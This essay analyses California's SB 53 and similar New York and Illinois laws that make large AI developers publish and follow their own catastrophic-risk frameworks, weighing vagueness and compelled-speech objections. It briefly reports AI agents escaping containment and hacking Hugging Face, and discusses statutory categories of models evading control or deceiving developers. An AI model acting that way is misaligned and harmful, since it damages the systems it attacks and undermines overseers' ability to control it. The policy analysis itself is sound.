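# Enforcing AI developers' own published safety frameworks: vagueness, compelled speech and the power to revise

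## How a company's own safety framework becomes a legal duty

A frontier AI framework is a document describing how a developer of highly capable AI models assesses and manages catastrophic risks from them. It covers which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, what it does when a model has one, and who in the company decides. AI companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make them compulsory for the largest developers. All three laws also let the state's attorney general seek a penalty from a developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

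Suppose a company covered by California's law promises in its framework not to release any model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon until outside experts have tested the filter that blocks such requests. A new model later turns out to have that ability. The outside test is running late and a competitor is about to launch, and the company releases the model with the filter untested. Even if nobody is harmed, the Attorney General can sue, and a court can fine the company up to $1 million for breaking its own rule. The state does not have to show that the filter was necessary or that a careful company would have waited. A rival whose framework never promised a filter could release an equally capable model without one and not be liable on this ground.

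Before these laws, the frameworks were voluntary. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with documents that tied levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. A company that missed or deleted a commitment answered mainly to its critics, staff and customers. California's legislature later credited the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice. But it also found that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient, and gave this as its reason for making the reporting mandatory.

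California's first attempt at a statute, SB 1047 of 2024, relied mainly on duties set by the state. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep their models from causing critical harms and to send the state formal statements of compliance. Earlier drafts would also have required them to make safety determinations about their models. The bill did require a written safety protocol, so it had something in common with what came later, but the protocol was subject to a standard of care that the company had not chosen. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting.

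### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. The next month State Senator Scott Wiener, who had carried SB 1047, rebuilt a smaller bill, SB 53, around the group's advice to "trust, but verify" (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, 2025). A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims.

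Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main provisions start at section 22757.10 of the Business and Professions Code. The account below follows the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

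### Whom the law binds, and for which dangers

Only "large frontier developers" must have a framework. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", which is a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

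Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must report critical safety incidents, avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. But the penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk would break the statute without facing its fine.

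These thresholds could become outdated, and the legislature seems to have anticipated this. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates, though only the legislature can adopt them.

The whole scheme turns on "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

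- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also does not cover biased hiring software or a chatbot that harms one user.

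SB 53 has a high threshold for a related duty, incident reporting. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's position was that the hack fell below the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A reportable "critical safety incident" must involve death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, or a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop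 new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026).

The duty to follow a framework does not depend on the reporting threshold, however. If a developer promises in its framework to contain risky tests in a particular way and then doesn't, it has broken the framework whether or not the consequences are bad enough to report.

### What the framework must describe

The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". It then lists ten subjects:

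1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
2. setting the thresholds that show whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations, meaning safeguards, on the strength of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
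5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report;
7. securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running internal governance that makes sure the company carries all this out;
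10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

This list mostly names subjects to cover. The requirement under each heading is weak, because the framework need only be one that "describes how" the developer "approaches" the subject. The statute doesn't require any test or minimum safeguard, or set a level of capability at which a company must hold a model back.

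On the second subject, one company might write that a model crosses its threshold if novices working with it complete a set list of laboratory planning tasks at twice the rate of novices without it. Another might write that it weighs a range of evidence and reaches a considered judgement about each model. Both have described an approach, but only the first has given the Attorney General a rule to check against test results. The second has promised little more than to exercise judgement.

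A developer might cover the fifth subject in one sentence, saying that it does not use third parties. Under a literal reading of the statute, that may count as a description of how the company approaches the matter. The state's best reply is probably the definition just quoted. A document that contains no actual protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk is hard to call a framework, and the statute penalises failure to publish a *compliant* document. That argument gives the state some minimum standard to enforce, though a low one.

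The drafting history helps the developer here. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) collects the official digests of the bill's successive versions. An earlier version required a "safety and security protocol" that described matters such as testing procedures "in specific detail". The final version replaced this with the framework, the ten subjects and the looser wording. A company defending a vague framework in court would argue from this change that the legislature had considered requiring specific detail and decided against it.

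### Three duties that are easy to run together

Section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The digest at the head of the bill omits "comply with", but the operative text and the penalty clause both include it. The requirement contains two separate duties, and a later subdivision bans certain statements.

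The publication duty requires a developer to write a framework covering the ten subjects and post it on its website. A developer breaches this duty by publishing nothing, or by publishing a document that skips a subject. It must also review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification. A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments the developer carried out under the framework, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

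The compliance duty, which requires a developer to do what its published framework says, is the unusual part of the design, and the statute describes it only briefly. The penalty clause applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". It applies even if the failure is not *material*, causes no harm and was unintentional. On a literal reading, a company violates the statute if its framework promises a safety review within 30 days and it finishes the review on day 31. The only mitigation is that the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

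Under the false-statement ban, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework. The ban isn't limited to documents that the law requires, so it could in principle cover a blog post or a remark at a press conference. It exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely believes a statement that the company's own test results plainly contradict, the statement is made in good faith but is probably not reasonable.

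The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements, not to the duty to comply with the framework. Suppose the company with the untested filter announces that outside experts have tested the filter, knowing that they have not. It has then broken its framework and made a false statement. If it instead makes the announcement because a contractor gave it a convincing forged report, the exception may well protect the statement, but the company has still breached its compliance duty, because the framework promised a test and none took place. If the company openly admits that it went ahead without the test, it has made no false statement but is still liable for going ahead.

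### Redactions, penalties and the Attorney General

SB 53 lets a developer redact parts of what it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

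The text does not directly address whether the compliance duty covers redacted passages. The more natural reading is that it does, since the developer must comply with the framework and a redaction changes only the public copy. In that case, no one outside the company can see part of the standard that binds it, and the public or the press would find it hard to notice a breach there.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. The statute does not define what counts as one violation, which may matter more than the cap. Under the penalty clause, a company that runs a model without a promised safeguard for 200 days could be found to have committed one violation or 200.

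Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, not competitors or injured members of the public. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries but cannot fine anyone under the Act. The Attorney General therefore depends heavily on information from inside the companies. Much of it will come from the transparency reports, which the developers write. The other obvious source is staff, some of whom the Act protects. If employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents tell the Attorney General about a violation, the frontier developer may not retaliate, and they can sue if it does. In the invented case, an engineer who knew that the outside test had never happened would probably be the state's best witness.

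### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that put it in final form (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment softened the act and brought it close to California's. Among other changes, it cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

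The table follows the official texts of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (an amending bill), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication duty | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Same wording as California |
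| Compliance duty | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a yearly outside audit |
| False-statement ban | Yes, with good-faith exception | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who sues for the penalty | Attorney General only | Attorney General; no private suits | Attorney General only |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
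| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework, compliance and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

The definitions of catastrophic risk and of a large frontier developer are the same in substance in all three states, and the ten subjects match almost word for word, so a developer can use one framework for all three. From 2027 New York's wording will probably determine how detailed that framework must be, because a description detailed enough for New York will satisfy the looser text in California and Illinois. From 2028 a single broken promise could be a first violation in all three states, with penalties of up to $3 million in total.

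New York's new office can also make rules to implement the act, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power. If the office used its power to define what "in detail" means for capability thresholds, for example, New York developers would still write their own frameworks, but the state would help decide how specific they had to be. The office can also fine developers $1,000 a day for failing to file a registration-style disclosure statement, as can the Illinois agency. In both states, penalties for breaking a framework are still left to the Attorney General and the courts.

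In Illinois, the duty to have a framework and comply with it starts in 2028, but the ban on false statements has no delayed start, so it applies from January 2027. By then the large developers will have frameworks online because California requires them. A false claim in 2027 about compliance with one of those frameworks could break Illinois law before Illinois requires developers to have one.

### The two constitutional objections

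The vagueness objection is that fining a company for departing from its own loosely worded safety framework neither gives fair notice of what is forbidden nor limits arbitrary enforcement, and due process requires both. The compelled-speech objection is that the First Amendment restricts the government's power to make a company speak, and these laws make developers publish their views on how likely a catastrophe is and how to prevent it, which are disputed questions.

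A challenge could come from the federal government as well as from a developer. An executive order by President Donald Trump directs the Justice Department to identify and challenge state AI laws, including those that may violate First Amendment rights (Bloomberg Government, *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, 2026).

A successful challenge would not necessarily invalidate a whole statute. All three laws have severability clauses, so a court that strikes down one provision leaves in force whatever can work without it. The false-statement ban could work fairly easily without the publication duty. The compliance duty would be weaker, because a company with no obligation to keep a framework could escape the duty by taking its framework down.

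## What supporters, free-speech critics and safety critics say

While SB 53 was a bill, supporters, trade associations and safety groups argued mainly about whether the law would work, what it would cost and how easily a company could get around it. Neither constitutional objection featured much in the public debate. Commentators have since found constitutional advantages in the design, but legislators gave other reasons for choosing it.

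### Why supporters let developers write the rule

SB 53's reasoning comes largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final report of Newsom's working group. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. The report's "trust but verify" slogan combines two claims, and the law acts more fully on one than the other.

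The case for trust rests on developers' control of information. A frontier developer runs the tests, sees where its safeguards fail and decides how much of this to release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the group's reasoning at length in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a July hearing, and again in its September analysis. The group compared AI companies to the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. It wrote that AI companies "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". Without that information, a legislature that tried to write safety standards would be guessing.

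However, the group recommended assessment by third parties instead of relying on the developers' word alone. It wrote that developers alone cannot fully understand a technology this new, and that third parties are more numerous and diverse and have no commercial ties to the company. If companies publish their practices and outsiders check them, people can see when a company falls behind, and competition raises safety standards instead of lowering them.

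The group noted that a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy might not be breaking any existing law. It concluded only that whistleblower protection should cover more than lawbreaking. SB 53 addresses the gap more directly by making it unlawful for a company to depart from its policy.

When Senator Scott Wiener announced the framework duty in July 2025, he said that it codified voluntary agreements the leading developers had already made and would create a level playing field. Testing takes time and safeguards can make a model less useful, so a company that keeps its promises is at a disadvantage against a less scrupulous rival. Anthropic, which *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) identifies as the only major developer to support the bill openly, told legislators that without such a duty companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in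 order to compete". This argument can be right even though Anthropic has an obvious interest in binding its rivals to a practice it already follows.

How much the law adds depends on how well companies were already keeping their promises. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says much of it codifies practices that major companies "already claim to follow", which leaves open whether they do. For a company that was doing everything in its policy, the law changes little except the consequences of backing out. It should matter more for a company like xAI, which Tran says has been criticized for opaque safety testing.

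John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. If a statute had fixed a particular test of whether models can help with biological weapons in 2025, every new model might have exceeded the test's highest score a year later. The legislature would then have to amend the law to replace the test, whereas a developer can replace a test in its own framework at any time.

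The fullest recent defence is the Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026, in which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, and they write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They also say California has yet to settle how detailed frameworks should be. The report is partly the designers' own account of the law, since Cuéllar is among the writers. He has since joined Anthropic, and another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the Act.

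Some of the praise is harder to attribute to prior commitment because it came from opponents of SB 1047. Tran lists three who described SB 53 as more balanced: Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Ben Brooks, a Harvard researcher; and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI.

### What industry groups objected to

According to Tran, OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against the bill, warning of duplicate reporting and slower innovation. The most specific objections are in two letters that the committee printed in its July analysis.

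Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, wrote that the definition of "catastrophic risk" was vague, lacked clear, objective thresholds, and left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". This objection applies even if a company writes its own framework clearly, because the state still defines the danger that the framework must address. If a developer cannot tell what counts as a model "evading" control, it cannot be sure how much its framework has to cover.

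The letter is careless in places, such as when it criticizes the phrase "materially likely", which does not appear in the definition the committee printed. The legislature later narrowed the definition. It dropped harm from a "scheme or course of conduct", leaving only single incidents, and limited the cyberattack and crime categories to models acting with no meaningful human oversight. But the final text has no technical criteria for evading control, so that part of the complaint is still valid.

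The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to holding developers to standards they wrote themselves. They argued that developers should not be "beholden" to a particular safeguard merely because their protocol names it, when a better one is available. For example, a framework might promise to screen every request with a particular filter, and the company's engineers might then build a more accurate one. If the company switched filters without amending the framework, it would break the law even though the change made its model safer.

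A supporter would answer that the company can amend the framework. This is a good answer, but it relies on revision being easy, which would also let the company switch to a method because it costs less, not because it works better.

The trade groups also asked the legislature to penalise only material failures, to require intent for a false statement, and to give companies at least 60 days to correct a breach. The exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith partly met the second request. On the other two, the September text was less favourable to them than the July draft. It dropped the tiered penalties that the bill's author had agreed to, along with a 30-day grace period for minor, unknowing breaches that endangered nobody. A developer that misreads a vague passage in its own framework therefore has no statutory right to a warning before it is penalised.

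### The free-speech case and where it comes from

Neither letter makes a First Amendment argument in the version the committee printed. Chamber of Progress objected to "forced transparency" because it was worried about trade secrets and security. The compelled-speech objection comes mainly from lawyers and companies challenging other disclosure laws, so anyone using it against SB 53 has to argue by analogy.

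a16z's *AI and the First Amendment*, a panel discussion hosted by Andreessen Horowitz, contains a good statement of it. Paul Mezzina, an appellate lawyer, explained that courts go easy on compelled statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial, such as nutrition labels, and are much harder on anything beyond that. His examples were California laws that make social media companies report on risks to children, drug companies explain their prices and other businesses report on climate risk. Opponents of each law say that it forces a company to give opinions on a controversial subject. Allon Kedem, another appellate lawyer on the panel, was asked about disclosures of AI safety practices and answered from the social media cases. Making a company set out its policies in categories the government has chosen, he said, "was itself a change of their message".

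A developer whose leaders think that AI escaping human control is fantasy could make this argument against SB 53. Left alone, the company would publish nothing about the subject, but SB 53 requires it to describe how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight. Readers will naturally assume from the description that the company takes the danger seriously. The Attorney General can then seek a penalty if the company doesn't do what it says. On this view, the state makes the company speak on a disputed subject, in the state's vocabulary, and can then punish it over what it said.

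The analogy is imperfect. Kedem was talking about policies on hate speech and harmful content, which are themselves about speech, while much of a safety framework describes conduct, such as who tests a model and how the company guards its weights. However, the likelihood of an AI catastrophe may be at least as contested as anything in a drug company's pricing report. The panel also raised the burden that disclosure duties can place on small developers, but this matters little here because small developers do not need a framework.

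Commentators also disagree about whether a law is easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge when the company chooses the words. William Jay, the third lawyer on the panel, thought challenges to simple government warnings would be the weakest, since readers can see that the message is the government's. By that reasoning, a document in the company's own voice is more of an intrusion. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws*, by contrast, places the compelled-speech risk in two other California laws, SB 243 on companion chatbots and AB 56 on social media, because the state drafts the disclosures they require.

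The lawsuits so far concern other statutes. According to LawAI, Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires disclosures about training data, and has appealed after a judge refused in March 2026 to block it. xAI has also sued over Colorado's SB 24-205, which imposes duties that the state wrote. NetChoice, a technology trade group, welcomed the Colorado suit and attacked that law's "vague and amorphous mandates". Daily Journal's *Tech groups press Newsom to veto more AI and social media bills* (2025) reported that on the day Newsom signed SB 53, NetChoice wrote to him asking for vetoes of five other bills. Its silence on SB 53 is weak evidence of its position, since it had little reason to request a veto of a bill he was signing that day.

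A voluntary commitment is the natural alternative for someone who objects to compulsion in principle. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes one from the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards self-regulation. The companies have also moved closer to accepting outside checks. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation that included independent testing, though they still disagreed about the federal government's role.

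### Why safety critics think the law asks too little

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, supports SB 53 as a first step but opposes using it as the model for a federal law. It mainly objects that companies can write weak rules for themselves. ARI argues that the statute doesn't stop a big AI company from saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they are important. The statute also doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market. And a company can discard an inconvenient commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy".

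The gap described in the second point exists only where the company has not promised to reduce such a risk or has withdrawn its promise, because the compliance duty makes any such promise in the framework binding. The first point assumes that a nearly empty document would count as a framework, which the state could dispute.

If ARI is right about the first point, though, what it sees as the law's worst weakness gives the state one of its better answers to the free-speech critics. A company that may publish its view that the danger is negligible is not being made to profess a belief it rejects. The developer in the earlier example could say openly that it considers loss of control a fantasy.

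Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* reaches a similar verdict by scoring SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance. It rates the law "partial" on security, transparency and cooperation, "vague" on five others, including safety and accountability, and "absent" on data stewardship and explainability. It concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles because of its deployment prohibitions, mandatory audits and regulatory board. Some of the low ratings result from the choice of principles, since a law about catastrophic risk could not be expected to score well on copyright in training data. The ratings for safety and accountability are more significant because those are the law's own aims.

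The critics' other main complaint is that nobody checks whether developers follow their frameworks. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions, and so to catch only fairly egregious cases. It supports its criticism by quoting the California working group that inspired the law: "Transparency alone is insufficient."

In July 2025 the Assembly committee compared self-assessment without independent oversight to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener accepted yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow, but by September the bill no longer included them. The auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's practices. This would have provided a way to catch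 vague frameworks before a dispute reached court.

The table compares the bill as the committee amended it in July with the September text, using the committee's two analyses.

| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
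| Risk assessments of internal use | Published online | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| False-statement ban | No good-faith exception | Good-faith exception |
| Duty to follow the document | "Implement" | "Implement, comply with" |

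Seven of the eight changes favour developers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee similarly says that the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The exception, in the last row, added the words "comply with", which spelled out the duty that makes SB 53 unusual. The same set of amendments removed the auditors who would have monitored compliance.

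A second article, San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says that the law now protects reports of only four types of safety incident, three of them only after someone has been injured or killed. That seems overstated, because the committee's summary also lists reports that a developer has violated the law's disclosure requirements. The loss of protection for contractors is more serious. In the earlier example of the untested filter, the outside experts would know better than almost anyone that the test never took place, but the Act would not protect them if they told the Attorney General.

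Illinois has since answered part of this criticism by requiring audits, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes this audit requirement as the only one in the United States. New York moved away from what the critics wanted when it amended the RAISE Act. ARI had praised the version the legislature first passed, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models posing unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amendment brought the act close to California's law.

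### Whether constitutional worries shaped the bill

California let developers write their own standards, but there is no known record that it did so to avoid a First Amendment challenge.

The July analysis describes the design as a way to carry out the working group's recommendations and says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Wiener spoke of trust, accountability and a level playing field. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reported that at the signing he called the law "commonsense guardrails to understand and reduce risk". The September analysis does not mention the First Amendment or compelled speech. In the July analysis, opponents complain that definitions are vague, and the committee itself calls a penalty clause vague, one whose amounts were still blank, but nobody connected vagueness with the choice to let companies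 write the rule.

The timing helps explain the silence. The two judiciary committees, where one would expect constitutional questions to come up, voted before the bill included a framework duty. When the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) appeared in April, the bill covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Assembly's judiciary committee approved it on 1 July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and amendments added the framework duty a week later. The final wording, in September, was also rushed. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Wiener himself "seemed unfamiliar" with significant late revisions at a press event that November, which makes it less likely that the text reflects a careful constitutional strategy. Legislative lawyers may still have given constitutional advice in private.

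The constitutional advantages of these laws are commentators' inferences. Akerman, a law firm, compares Illinois's law to federal securities regulation because the law on its face gives the state no power "to say which models or outputs are good or bad" and leaves that judgement to the public. The comparison fits the duty to publish a framework, but it fits the duty to follow it less well. Securities disclosure law mainly punishes companies for misleading investors, while these laws also punish a company for abandoning its framework even if it is honest about doing so.

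A law can have an advantage in court that nobody planned, because the court will look mostly at what the law requires. The drafters' reasons still matter, because California has to name the public interest that a compelled disclosure serves in order to defend it. The interests that appear in the record are informing policymakers and holding companies accountable. There is much less in the record about helping customers choose a product, which is the usual purpose of a factual label.

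### Three questions on which the views part

Supporters say that a company that finds its own rule unclear should have written it more clearly. The trade groups can answer that the state supplied the terms the framework is built on, and that a description of evolving research was never meant to be read as a penal code. Safety critics doubt that unclear wording will hurt developers, because they expect companies to write vaguely on purpose so that no one can prove a breach.

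The compelled-speech dispute is over whether a company's freedom to write its own framework makes up for having no choice about publishing one. It largely does if the constitutional injury is being made to repeat the state's message. But if the injury is having to address a contested subject at all, choosing the words helps less, and penalizing the company for not living up to them makes the injury worse.

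The trade groups want developers to be free to revise their frameworks so that they can replace a promised safeguard as soon as they find a better one. Bailey's argument from speed also assumes that frameworks will change often. ARI thinks the same freedom would let developers escape any commitment in their frameworks. As a compromise, SB 53 allows changes but requires developers to publish a justification for material ones. Whether that protects anyone depends on what developers can pass off as a justification.

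## Whether a self-written standard answers the vagueness objection

Supporters of SB 53 answer the vagueness objection by saying that a company cannot complain of not understanding a rule it wrote itself. That seems right when the promise is clear. The answer is weaker when the company's words have two plausible meanings, because a court may choose the one the company did not intend. OpenAI and a watchdog group had a dispute over such wording in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect.

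### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The Supreme Court's decision in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) is a standard statement of the vagueness doctrine. Richard Grayned demonstrated outside an Illinois high school and was convicted under a city ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The Court explained that a vague law can trap people who had no way of knowing their conduct was illegal. Such a law also lets police, judges and juries make basic policy choices case by case, according to their own views. But the Court upheld the ordinance. It wrote that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language", and thought the school setting made the meaning clear enough.

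In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's rulings against broadcasters because they had not had fair notice of the policy it applied to them. For years the Commission had not punished broadcasters for a single stray swear word. It then tightened its policy and applied the new version to programmes that had already aired, fining ABC and its affiliates about $1.24 million over a few seconds of nudity in a police drama. A developer could also argue that it lacked fair notice if the Attorney General sued over a 2026 release using a reading of its framework that nobody had suggested at the time.

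Businesses generally get less protection from vague laws than demonstrators do. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a village ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Court upheld the ordinance and explained why economic rules can be less precise. Such rules often cover a narrower subject, and businesses can be expected to read the law before they act. A business may also be able to ask the regulator what a rule means. Civil penalties are less serious than criminal ones, and a requirement that the offender knew what it was doing can make up for some imprecision. But the Court also said that a law that might inhibit protected speech has to be clearer.

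*Hoffman Estates* also limits who can challenge a law as vague. The shop plainly marketed its pipes for drug use by displaying them near magazines and books about drugs, so it could not rely on doubts about how the ordinance applied to other shops. The Supreme Court later loosened this rule a little in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a criminal case, when it rejected the idea that a vague law is valid merely because some conduct clearly falls within it. But a developer that openly broke a clear promise would still have a hard time defending itself by arguing that another developer's promise was ambiguous.

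SB 53's compliance duty looks fairly safe by these standards, since it governs how large companies run their businesses and carries only civil fines. A requirement of knowledge or intent would have helped the state, but the duty lacks one. The publication duty and the false-statement ban both regulate speech, so a court would probably expect them to be more precise.

### What a developer gains from writing the rule

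The authorship argument extends the reasoning in *Hoffman Estates*. The shop in that case could read the village's ordinance and ask about it, but couldn't rewrite it. A developer chooses every word of its framework and knows what tests its staff can run. If its lawyers worry about a promise of "robust" testing, they can replace "robust" with a number of hours before anyone relies on the sentence. A company with that much control would have difficulty arguing that it lacked fair warning of what its framework required.

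A developer knows what it meant by its own framework, but a court enforcing that framework would probably ask how a reasonable reader would understand it. The court could hardly rely on the developer's private intention, because a developer accused of a breach could always invent a convenient one afterwards. The two meanings are usually the same, but when they differ, a developer can do exactly what it planned and still breach its framework.

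Treating a company as one author is also a simplification. Policy staff may draft a framework, lawyers edit it and executives approve it, and engineers who didn't help draft it then have to apply it to a model nobody had imagined. Some frameworks also predate the law. OpenAI published the version at issue in the 2026 dispute in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, when a badly worded sentence could expose it only to criticism. But after the signing, OpenAI had three months before the law took effect to reread the document as a legal text.

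The company's authorship of its framework does much less to answer the concern about arbitrary enforcement. SB 53 has no exception for trivial breaches and no grace period, and a long framework may contain dozens of promises. The Attorney General could overlook ten late safety reviews at one company and sue another over one. If the promise was clear, the vagueness doctrine mostly allows this, because enforcers always have to choose their cases. The doctrine targets enforcers who get to decide what the rule is. When a framework is unclear, the Attorney General picks a reading and threatens a fine based on it, and it makes little difference that the company wrote the words.

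That power has some limits. Only one office can sue for the penalty, a court decides independently what the framework means, and the fine depends on how severe the violation was. However, a law under which the state wrote the standard could have the same limits, so they are no reason to prefer a self-written standard.

### The words the state still supplies

A developer writes its framework around terms that the legislature chose, including "catastrophic risk", "materially" and "approaches". If one of these terms is too vague, the vagueness objection stands even though the developer wrote the rest of the framework.

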